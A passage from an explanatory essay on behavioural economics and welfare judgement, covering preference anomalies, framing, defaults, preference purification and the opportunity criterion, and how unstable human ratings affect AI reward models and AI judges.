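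| Oprea's format | 78% | 14 points | 60% | 4 points |
| Oprea's format with a reminder | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |

The riskless patterns mostly faded when people understood that there was no risk. In the second condition, people's descriptions showed that they mistook riskless tasks for risky ones 12% of the time. They took the "safe" option in 71% of the tasks they misread and in 53% of the others. But caution about real gambles was slightly stronger among people who made no comprehension errors.

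These results count against Oprea's explanation for two patterns, caution over small sums and the common ratio effect. Bernheim and colleagues did not test loss aversion. The results also do not show that people value gambles without error, because Bernheim and colleagues found that their check on people's understanding missed many mistakes in the riskless tasks, and it may have missed some in the risky ones.

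The same experiments weaken one piece of evidence for the noise view. Enke and Graeber had measured noise by asking people how sure they were of their answers. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident in a risky choice, the most important reason in half of the cases was that the option they had chosen might not pay off. People's top reasons suggested in only 22% of cases that they could have made a better decision. The figure rose to 38% with a question that Enke and his co-authors had worded to separate doubt about the decision from doubt about the payoff. Low confidence may still predict which answers bunch towards the middle, but it does not reliably indicate that someone regards her choice as a mistake.

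In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) argues that prospect theory would survive even if Oprea were right about the mirrors. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, such as sensitivity to changes in brightness and temperature, and wrote that it leads to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Finding the same patterns without risk therefore supports the theory as a description of behaviour. The finding would be a problem only for people who treat the patterns as a taste that policymakers should respect.

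Enke, Graeber and Oprea applied the same idea to delay in *Complexity and Time*. They replaced the delay with arithmetic, asking people to value an immediate payment after it had been reduced several times by a fixed percentage. For example, $50 reduced by 4% twelve times is worth $30.64. People's errors resembled the extreme short-run impatience that researchers find when payments are delayed, and people who made larger errors also made more unusual choices about delayed money.

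This may explain some apparent present bias over money. It explains the transcription experiment at Berkeley less convincingly, because when people divided the work a second time, the work was closer in time but the arithmetic was no harder.

### Showing people the rules they have broken

People can understand each of their choices and still not notice that two of them conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested what happens when people do notice. They first asked participants which rules they wanted their choices between gambles to obey, including transitivity and the rule that the common ratio effect violates. Participants had a reason to answer seriously, because a rule they accepted could later be used to choose for them. The researchers also offered opposite rules to check that people were not just agreeing with everything.

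Participants then chose between gambles. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they were shown the conflict and could change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. Most people had accepted the standard rules, and they revised their choices more often than they gave up a rule. This is good evidence that many people regard such violations as mistakes, even though they had understood each gamble.

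In 1974, Slovic and Tversky had found people much less willing to revise their choices. They gave students a pair of choices in which people often violate a closely related rule, then showed them written arguments for and against obeying it. Most of those who had broken the rule stood by their choices. The order of events may explain the difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted a rule in the abstract before they saw where it conflicted with what they wanted to choose, and someone who has just endorsed a rule may want to appear consistent. Slovic and Tversky's students were shown an argument against the rule at the same time as the rule itself.

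Revising inconsistent choices also doesn't show which one was the mistake. Suppose someone takes a sure $20 over an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 16% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $20. She can make her choices consistent by changing either one. If she had a settled attitude to risk all along, she should end up with the same pair of answers whichever question she reconsiders first.

### Asking the same people again

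People with settled preferences should also give similar answers on different days. Chapman and colleagues found correlations of about 0.4 over six months for both loss aversion and attitudes to risk, which is fairly typical of choices between gambles. For a 2017 paper, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 people 39 measures of risk-taking and retested some participants six months later. People's stated general willingness to take risks was much more stable than their behaviour in gambling tasks, and results from different tasks were only weakly related. A later review of data from 579,114 people, by Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, found the same difference in stability.

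Patience looks moderately stable. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger measured the time preferences of about 1,400 people over two years. Average patience did not change, and people's answers in different years were clearly correlated. Some people's answers did shift, but the shifts were unrelated to changes in their income or family circumstances.

A low correlation may mean that preferences have changed or that the test is a poor one. Repeating the test after ten minutes would help to show which. If the correlation is 0.4 after ten minutes and 0.4 after six months, the preference has probably not changed and the task is noisy. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.4, something about the person has changed. A high correlation may not reflect stable preferences either. Oprea's mirrors suggest that some people are consistently more prone to error than others, so a test that measures errors could give stable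 results for years.

### Why a vanishing effect does not reveal a hidden preference

Effects shrink most reliably when they arise because people do not know how a task works, as with mistakes about mirrors and the reluctance to trade among people who have never traded. Preference reversals shrink when they repeatedly cost people money, but using real bets is not enough by itself. Caution over small gambles and the common ratio effect persist even when people understand each choice, though many people stop showing the common ratio effect when they see that it breaks a rule they accept. Some professionals still show signs of loss aversion.

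The preference people show after practice may not be one they had from the start. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in 2003 by having people buy and sell lotteries in repeated markets. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to shrink, but people's valuations also moved towards the prices at which earlier rounds had traded. From those prices, people could learn what others would pay, but not how much they themselves would enjoy the lottery.

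Suppose a woman would at first pay £4 for a mug and sell it for £8. In a market where mugs trade at £5, practice might bring both prices to about £5. In a market where they trade at £7, it might bring both to about £7. An observer who saw only one market might conclude that she had discovered what the mug was worth to her.

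## Which choice should count when a person's choices conflict

Practice and reflection do not always uncover a settled preference, so a doctor, a pension designer or an AI system acting for someone needs another way to decide which of that person's choices to follow. Economists have usually held that a person's own choices show what is good for her, and that what is good for her does not depend on how the options are presented. These two principles conflict when her choices change with the presentation. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts existing proposals for inferring a person's welfare from her behaviour by which of the two principles they use.

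### Counting only the choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) base judgments of what is better for a person on her choices as far as possible. They define A as better than B for her if she never chooses B when A is available. If she ranks three options A, B, C under one frame and B, A, C under another, then A and B are both better than C, but neither is better than the other.

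- She never takes C when she could have A or B, so both are better for her than C.
- She takes A over B under one frame and B over A under the other, so A and B stay unranked.

Someone choosing for her should therefore avoid C, but her choices give no reason to pick A over B or B over A.

This ranking can never form a cycle, however erratic the person is. If A were better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, she couldn't choose any of them from a menu of all three, because A rules out B, B rules out C, and C rules out A. She has to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The proof requires knowing, or being able to predict, what she would choose from every finite menu, including the menu of three.

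If she would choose an option from a menu under at least one frame, the ranking also never places anything else on that menu above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property leaves at least as many pairs unranked.

All this depends on separating frames from options, which was the difficulty in the example of the polite guest and the last apple. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner made the choice for the person. A red car would still be red, so colour belongs to the option. But it would no longer be "the car she chose at the last minute", so the timing of a choice belongs to the frame. They treat hunger as part of the outcome because it affects what eating a snack is like, whoever chose the snack.

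Because the ranking never overrules anyone, it often gives no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel show that changing only the frame always has an ambiguous effect on welfare, so a pension designer can't use the ranking to determine which default is better for an employee.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made by people who misperceived their options. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. It would be absurd to infer that they wanted to step in front of a car. Bernheim and Rangel would accept a test of knowledge or even a brain scan as evidence of misperception, but only to decide which choices count, never as a substitute for choice. Bernheim argues elsewhere that attempts to measure well-being directly, or to infer it from choices, face serious conceptual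 difficulties.

### Learning from people whom the frame does not move

To apply this ranking, a researcher must know what the same person would choose under every frame, but most records show each person's choice under only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much researchers can still learn about a group from such records.

Suppose a company offers pension plans A and B. The share of employees who end up with A is 80% when A is the default and 40% when B is the default.

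1. The 40% who take A when they have to ask for it would also take it as the default, so they always want A.
2. The 20% who reject A when it is the default always want B.
3. The remaining 40% take whichever plan is the default.

Of the 60% who choose consistently, two-thirds want A. The calculation works even though nobody knows which employees would have followed the default, but it needs four assumptions:

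- The default affects what people choose but not which plan is better for them.
- Chance, or something close to it, determines who gets which default.
- People who would choose the same plan under both defaults prefer that plan.
- The default never pushes anyone the other way.

The third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under every frame. An employee who undervalues her old age may refuse to save under either default, and would wrongly count as preferring not to save. The fourth fails if some people are contrarians, who choose an option only when it is not the default. If 10% of employees were contrarians, the same records would mean that 30% always choose A, 10% always choose B and 50% follow the default, so A's share among the consistent employees would be three-quarters. Goldin and Reck prove that overlooking contrarians always pulls the estimate towards one half, so with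 these figures, two-thirds is a lower limit on A's share.

None of this shows what the followers want. The share of all employees who prefer A could be anywhere from 40%, if every follower prefers B, to 80%, if every follower prefers A. There are good reasons to doubt that followers are split like everyone else. People with a lot at stake are more likely to bother to opt out. If B's supporters would lose a great deal by ending up with A, while A's supporters would hardly mind B, then B's supporters will be overrepresented in the consistent group. Followers may also be younger, busier or less used to financial decisions, and want different things for those reasons.

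Goldin and Reck suggest comparing followers with consistent people who resemble them. Suppose half the company's employees are new and half have been there for years:

| Employees | Take A when it is the default | Take A when it is not | Follow the default | A's share among the consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 96% | 24% | 72% | 86% |
| Long-serving | 64% | 56% | 8% | 61% |
| All | 80% | 40% | 40% | 67% |

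Most followers are new, and new employees who choose consistently tend to want A. If the followers in each half want what their consistent colleagues want, about 73% of the whole company prefers A. This estimate could still be wrong if followers differ from those colleagues in ways the records leave out, such as how much each person has at stake.

Another method is to change how easily the default sways people without changing what they want, for example by giving them more time. Suppose that with more time, 70% choose A when it is the default and 50% choose it when it is not. Then 50% choose A and 30% choose B regardless of the default, and each group is ten points larger than before. The people who stopped following the default split evenly between A and B, which suggests that two-thirds is too high a guess for the share who prefer A among those who still follow it.

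Goldin and Reck applied their methods to records of automatic enrolment in employers' pension plans. The employees whom the default swayed most were more likely to prefer being enrolled. Under assumptions that Goldin and Reck consider plausible, most employees preferred to take part, though those likely to leave the firm within two years were more likely than others to prefer not to.

On the construction view, some followers may have no preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck accept that the analysis could then cover only the consistent group. The company could still choose sensibly between the defaults. If the followers do not mind which option they get, and opting out is equally tiresome for everyone else, A is the better default because 20% of employees would have to opt out of it, compared with 40% for B.

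### Correcting the error

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein go further and propose making people "better off, as judged by themselves", by which they mean helping people get what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take the food displayed most prominently. The manager has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them, and Thaler and Sunstein think she should arrange the food to make the customers better off.

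Preference purification means removing the effects of error from a person's choices and serving the preferences that remain. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker gave it a mathematical form in 2001. They imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who had earlier answered questions about hypothetical gambles with her health. If her answers conflict, the doctor fits prospect theory to them, then sets loss aversion to 1 and replaces the distorted probability weights with the true probabilities. The doctor keeps the patient's values for different states of health and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

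Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the proposal treats each person as a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Purification can give the cafeteria manager an answer only if this inner chooser ranks the foods the same way however she displays them. They argue that nobody has shown that such a chooser exists or explained how it would reason.

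Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. The experiment gives Joe perfect information, reasoning and self-control but leaves his feelings unchanged. He knows how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but this need not settle how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasons leave the matter open, he may as well follow his inclination to take whatever is in front of him, and he makes no error of reasoning by doing so. His choices can therefore still depend on the display after all his errors have been corrected.

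Infante and colleagues argue that even if a fully rational Joe would settle on one ranking and stick to it, he might have to choose that ranking arbitrarily. The manager cannot know which one he would pick, and it would be latent in the real Joe "only in the most tenuous sense".

Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the pricing is confusing has made a mistake. The size of the bill is an external standard for judging her choice, but the choice between cake and fruit has no such standard. The researchers make part of the same criticism of Bernheim and Rangel, since discarding suspect choices is also a way of purifying preferences.

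The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification as a way to measure welfare, replied that it does not require an inner chooser. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her, and regrets each one. We can infer from these attitudes alone that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. In their rejoinder, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

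A more general version of Hausman's defence defines a purified preference as one that is consistent with the rest of a person's attitudes, whatever process produced them. This version avoids the doubtful psychology, but a person can often reconcile conflicting attitudes in several ways. The woman could give up the binges, or she could decide that an occasional cake is worthwhile and stop regretting it. Her regret is some evidence for the first option. Joe has no regrets either way, so consistency alone doesn't settle what the manager should put at the front.

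Purification is therefore well supported when people would recognise a particular mistake, such as misreading a tariff or making a choice that breaks a rule they accept on reflection. It has much less support when a person understands her options and has reasons on both sides. It is also inappropriate if the information view correctly explains a particular default, because an employee who takes the default as advice from someone better informed has made no error.

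### Protecting opportunities

Sugden's alternative, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to stop ranking outcomes on people's behalf. He thinks economists should advise the people affected, not an imagined planner. In his view, each person has reason to want the opportunity to get whatever she may turn out to want and is willing to pay for. On this opportunity criterion, one menu is better for her than another if it offers everything the other does and more, even if her preferences are inconsistent. If Joe wants cake today and fruit tomorrow, a cafeteria that sells both serves him better than one that sells only fruit, and nobody has to decide which choice reflects what he really wants.

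The criterion cannot rank a menu of only cake against a menu of only fruit. It also cannot rank two defaults that are equally easy to leave, because both offer the same options.

More options do not always seem to help. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam when it is offered with any one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. On the opportunity criterion, the thirty flavours are an improvement. On Bernheim and Rangel's ranking, taking the jam or nothing could each be best for her, since she chose the jam over nothing when there were only two flavours.

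Addiction is a harder case. An online casino gives a former gambler one more option, and even if she loses her savings there, the casino still counts as a gain for her under the criterion. Sugden's view that people can take responsibility for each choice as they make it is attractive when the choice is about cake, but less so when the person's ability to judge the option is impaired. Bernheim and Rangel cite evidence from neuroscience to argue that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so a user who encounters a cue associated with the drug overestimates how rewarding the drug will be. They would therefore disregard the choices she makes around such cues and follow the ones she makes elsewhere, such as a decision to lock the drug away.

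The same problem applies to nearly all the choices of young children and people with severe dementia. Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making is intact. A defender of the opportunity criterion could make exceptions for all these cases, but would then need a theory of when a choice is impaired, which the criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

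### Compensating someone for a loss

Suppose a council wants to withdraw a resident's parking permit and asks how much it should pay her. She would not sell the permit for less than £712. But if she had no permit and could have either a permit or cash, she would take any sum above £312. (These are the typical valuations from the 1990 mug experiment, multiplied by 100.)

If the council counts only choices that never conflict, a payment above £712 leaves her better off and one below £312 leaves her worse off. This rule gives no answer for payments between the two. The council might get one by asking whether losing the permit would hurt her even if somebody else made the decision. If so, the loss is part of the outcome rather than an effect of framing, and £712 is what the permit is worth to someone who has one.

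The council could instead look for residents whose answers do not depend on whether they have a permit. Suppose 30% of permit holders would sell for £500, and 70% of people without permits would choose £500 over a permit. Then 30% of residents always prefer the money, 30% always prefer the permit and 40% prefer to stay as they are. The consistent residents are evenly split, so £500 is a reasonable estimate of what a permit is worth to a typical member of this group. But the resident in question is not in this group, because at £500 she would keep a permit if she had one and take the cash if she did not.

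A council that corrects errors must decide which figure is wrong. The method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for doctors treats loss aversion as a bias, which would bring the payment down to about £312. Infante and colleagues point out that the gap between the high and low prices for the mugs looks irrational, but that this does not show which price is wrong. Evidence that people overestimate how much small losses will upset them supports the lower figure, though it is less persuasive for a permit that someone uses every day to get to work.

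Under the opportunity criterion, the council should not withdraw the permit, however much it pays her, because withdrawing it removes an option. It should offer to buy the permit and let her refuse. She will then either keep her parking space or get at least £712.

### Penalising people for putting things off

Suppose an employer is considering a fine for staff who skip the task from the earlier example, which takes 6 units of effort and brings 8 units of benefit the next day. Someone with a β of 0.7 values the task at 1.4 the day before it is due and at −0.4 on the day.

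She chooses the task at one time and rejects it at another, so Bernheim and Rangel's ranking places neither option above the other. Asking her which choice she would rather follow does not help, because she has to answer before the day of the task. She would be answering from the same distance in time as when she made her original plan, so her answer cannot show whether that distance improves her judgement.

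Their ranking can fail to order two plans even when she prefers the same one at every moment. In the earlier two-day version of the task, she prefers doing both tasks to doing neither on every day, but skips both if she decides one day at a time. If every choice counts, ending up with neither when she could have had both is enough to leave the plans unranked.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore consider discarding decisions made in stages and keeping those that settle a whole plan at once. Doing both tasks then ranks above doing neither. The effect is stronger when someone is dividing money smoothly over time, because the best plan is then the one she would choose at the very start. If two plans differ in what she spends today, she can choose between them only today, because tomorrow is too late to change today's spending. No later choice can therefore contradict the one she makes now. If the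 first period is short, this approach comes close to judging her by her long-run preferences.

Without such a restriction, the ranking gives little guidance about the distant future. Suppose β is 0.95, each period is a day and δ is 1. One plan ranks above another only if it comes out better even when a benefit 30 days away is given a weight of 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, and the same benefit under the other plan is given a weight of 0.95. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their ranking may then be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

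The method of learning from consistent people can also give the wrong answer here, although Goldin and Reck allow nearness in time to count as a frame. Suppose 80% of staff agree to the task a day ahead, but only 40% agree when asked on the day. As with the pensions, two-thirds of the consistent staff want to do it, and assuming the same split among the rest gives 67% overall. This estimate is too low if nearness distorts people's judgement, because the advance answers are then right and 80% are better off doing the task. It is too high if people only appreciate the effort when they face it, because the answers on the day are then right and the figure is 40%.

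Thaler and Sunstein's standard includes complete self-control, so under it the plan counts and the fine is justified, provided it is large enough to work. An employer who applies that standard has already decided that the worker judged better when planning the task than when tired at the desk.

Under the opportunity criterion, the employer could let staff sign up for the fine but should not impose it. A voluntary fine helps only those who foresee their own reversal. It also poses a problem for the criterion, because it adds an option today but removes one tomorrow, when anyone who signed up can no longer skip the task for free. Comparing the options on each menu cannot show whether that person has gained or lost overall.

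## What human ratings of AI answers measure

Developers who train a model on human feedback face the same problem as pension designers, but with less information. Pension designers can compare what employees choose under different defaults. Most AI feedback datasets record each person's opinion of an answer only once, under one wording and one screen layout, so nobody can tell from the data whether that person would give the same opinion again.

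Ghafouri and colleagues studied two public datasets in which people had sometimes judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, people talk to AI systems and score the answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, people score how harmful a request to an AI system is, from 0 to 100.

### Four kinds of response

In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases where one person had given the same model's answer to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types:

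| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Cases | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever she notices | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
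| Measurement artefact | The person misread the answer or the task | An answer that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may be unsettled | An answer agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

These counts do not show how common each type is. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at ratings that conflicted, so people who gave steady ratings could not appear. They also sorted the cases largely by content. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about it. Some of the repeated exchanges may not have been true repeats, because people in PRISM score answers during a conversation, and "you're welcome" may deserve a higher score after good advice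 than after bad.

The paper's figures for how often ratings conflict are hard to use. One table lists 136 conflicts among 683 pairs in PRISM (20%), while another, with the same cut-offs, lists 24,138 among 43,933 (55%). The researchers matched pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 conflicts involved the same answer. In the rest, a person gave different scores to different answers to practically the same prompt, which is what raters are supposed to do.

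### The same request in different words

PluriHarms allows a test of framing. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests they judged equivalent, and found that 16.7% of the 281 pairs of ratings were more than 30 points apart.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied, or what | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
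| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of raters gave the two wordings very different scores, but the averages are almost the same because some scores went up and others went down. This is what the noise view predicts, and a developer could deal with it by asking more people. Scores for the Goldman Sachs pair look steadier, but they are near the bottom of the scale, where they have little room to differ.

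Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift, and its two versions may not mean the same thing to a lay reader. One is a question about how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other is a request for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Maximising output sounds like something a power station might want to do, so a lower score could reflect a sensible inference from the wording. The evidence for a framing effect in this dataset therefore comes from one pair of prompts, and the information view can reasonably explain it.

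### Whether inconsistent raters change the verdict

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within each theme. They divided this by the variation expected in the same number of that person's scores drawn at random. They then compared verdicts from small samples of all raters with verdicts from the half with the lowest ratios.

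This measure does not involve asking anyone the same question twice. Prompts about one theme can differ greatly in severity, so someone who carefully distinguishes between them will look inconsistent.

The top of the scale causes a further problem, because strict raters' scores have less room to vary. Suppose a lenient person scores three harmful prompts 50, 70 and 90, and three mild ones 0, 10 and 20. A strict person adds 30 to each score but cannot go above 100, so she gives the harmful prompts 80, 100 and 100, and the mild ones 30, 40 and 50.

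- The lenient person's scores for the harmful prompts have a variance of 400, and all her scores have a variance of 1,280, so her ratio is 0.31.
- The strict person's figures are 133 and 947, so her ratio is 0.14.

Neither person has contradicted herself, but the strict one looks more than twice as consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of their raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, and concluded that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. The limit of the scale could produce at least some of this difference.

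The published figure of 18.6% seems to add two counts together. According to the paper's appendix, verdicts changed on 17 of PluriHarms' 150 prompts (about 11%) when the researchers used only the more consistent half, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Since using the less consistent half also changed verdicts, some of the changes probably come from using a different group of people, whatever their consistency.

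Researchers have done proper retests on political and moral questions. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated with their answers from months before. Moral judgements may be steadier, at least over short periods. In 2024 Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked people which patient should get the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Most people had a clear leaning, but on average they changed their answers to the controversial cases roughly 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard.

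### Justifying an answer they had rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained half of their choices on a separate page. The page showed the answer they had picked, except four times per person, when it showed the one they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

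People's explanations suggest they remembered more than this. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the person had chosen, and in 21% it fitted the swapped one. Most of the others were too vague to fit either. Wu used AI models to sort the explanations, with manual checks.

Wu's experiment shows that people were only weakly attached to their choices. In an earlier study that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of swaps that reversed their moral opinions, so they seem to care more about those opinions than about which of two unfamiliar answers is better. The 91% does not mean that most labels in AI training data are wrong. In ordinary labelling, the platform records the person's click, and Wu's swap came after the click, so it could not corrupt the label. Professional platforms also often keep both answers on the screen, which would make a swap easier to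 notice.

The answers in Wu's study came from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, so many of the comparisons must have been close.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu then trained reward models on the same dataset after reversing some of its labels at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5. The average score gap between the preferred answer and the other shrank much faster. For the smaller model, the gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

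The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose people choose A over B 75% of the time, which gives a score gap of 1.10. If 30% of the labels are then reversed at random, A's share becomes

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60

and the gap falls to 0.41. A still has the higher score, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher registers no change.

With half of the labels reversed, the share is 50% and a model can learn nothing from them. Wu used a model trained on such labels to pick the best of 64 answers. A second model, trained on the original labels, scored these picks no higher than random ones. The first model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the method was working.

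The effect of labeling errors also depends on which comparisons they affect. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. Wu finds this worrying because people are least sure in close comparisons. But an unsure person picks each answer some of the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. The test therefore shows what a consistent bias in close comparisons would do, and overstates the harm from uncertainty alone.

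### Scoring answers and comparing them

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested procedure invariance on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early language model. Thirteen people scored answers one at a time, from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in pairs. The two methods disagreed in 59% of cases, but most of these disagreements were not reversals.

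| Result | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both methods favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both methods gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One method gave a tie and the other did not | 45.0% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

A seven-point scale produces many ties, especially when most answers get high marks, as they did here. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

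Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so even this 34% combines the effect of the method with differences between people, and the study can't separate them. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, the agreement was only 63%, counting half a point when just one side called a tie. Lichtenstein and Slovic, by contrast, could attribute their reversals to the method because the same students had both chosen and priced the bets.

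The choice of method still affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on separate scores, both supplied by the language model GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the picks against answers from a third model. When people compared answers, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points, clearly more than the 5.3 points from the model trained on scores. When people scored the answers one at a time, the gains were almost the same, at 4.3 and 5.0 points.

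### One score for two frames

Since the Bradley-Terry formula leaves out the frame, a reward model has to combine whatever frames the data contain. Suppose that 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B when the instructions stress accuracy, and 25% do when the instructions stress warmth. If 80% of the labels come from the first version and 20% from the second, A's overall share is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65

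and the fitted score gap is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. The gap is 1.10 in favour of A under the first version and 1.10 in favour of B under the second, so 0.62 describes neither. With equal numbers of each, the gap would be zero. The score can therefore change because a company adjusted its labelling schedule, even if nobody's reactions changed.

The pooled figure of 65% correctly predicts the share of later readers who will prefer A if they meet the two situations in the same 80/20 mix. But the mix in training data usually depends on what was convenient for the people collecting it.

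Pooling ratings does more damage when the mix of raters differs from one kind of question to another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts who ask specialised questions and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn to favour jargon in answers to such questions, although a patient who asked one might want plain language. Assigning prompts to raters at random would break the link between who asks and what they ask, but raters would still differ in their preferences, so the model would still need information about who was rating.

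### How far averaging and better models help

One defense of current practice is that individually unreliable ratings can be reliable when combined. Suppose each person picks the better of two answers 65% of the time and errors are independent. A majority of five people is right 76% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 99.9% of the time. Few developers ask 101 people about one pair, but a reward model does something similar by learning from many comparisons of similar answers. The app prompts in PluriHarms are a real example of how combining ratings can help, since individual scores varied widely but the averages barely moved.

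Many comparisons are also easy, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their own measure gives the defence some support. Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than within random sets of their scores, so the ratings as a whole are far from noise.

Averaging does not remove a shift that most raters share. One response is to use a richer statistical model, which might give each rater an error rate or allow for a habit of clicking on the left. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but they go too far in arguing that the models would still treat "no view" and "a view that depends on the frame" as different amounts of the same noise, since a model could include a separate category for people with no view.

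The lack of suitable data is a more serious obstacle. If every rater sees the same version of a question, no model can infer how they would have answered another version. To learn whether people favour the left side of the screen, a developer has to vary which answer appears there.

### Treating feedback as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with people who answer questions they have no opinion on, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose borrowing survey methods for AI ratings. A developer could repeat 5% to 8% of the items for each rater, with at least 20 others in between so that they don't remember their answers. If five people each rate 2,000 answers at 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

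More ambitious projects could write two equivalent versions of some questions, such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not produce an equivalent version, because it adds a requirement. The researchers also recommend letting people answer "unsure" without penalty. For datasets that many developers will use, they suggest retesting after a week or two and interviewing some raters about how they reach their judgements.

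Interviews with raters matter because a consistent rater may still be measuring the wrong thing. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Both could rate consistently on every retest, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste. Asking about accuracy, completeness and tone separately would reduce this problem, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each.

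It is less clear what a developer should do with the results. Removing inconsistent raters may remove people who see good reasons on both sides, and would change whose views the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to change how people give preferences.

### Training with less human judgement

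Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by training on results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. These results don't depend on a rater's mood or reading of the instructions. But this works only where there is a right answer to check. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that human judgement remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where people's ratings are probably least stable.

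Developers also use AI models instead of people to judge answers. These models do not get tired, but irrelevant features of an answer can change their verdicts. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers each of four openly available models favoured. They then told another AI model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style without changing its content. The judges' verdicts flipped about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each answer separately.

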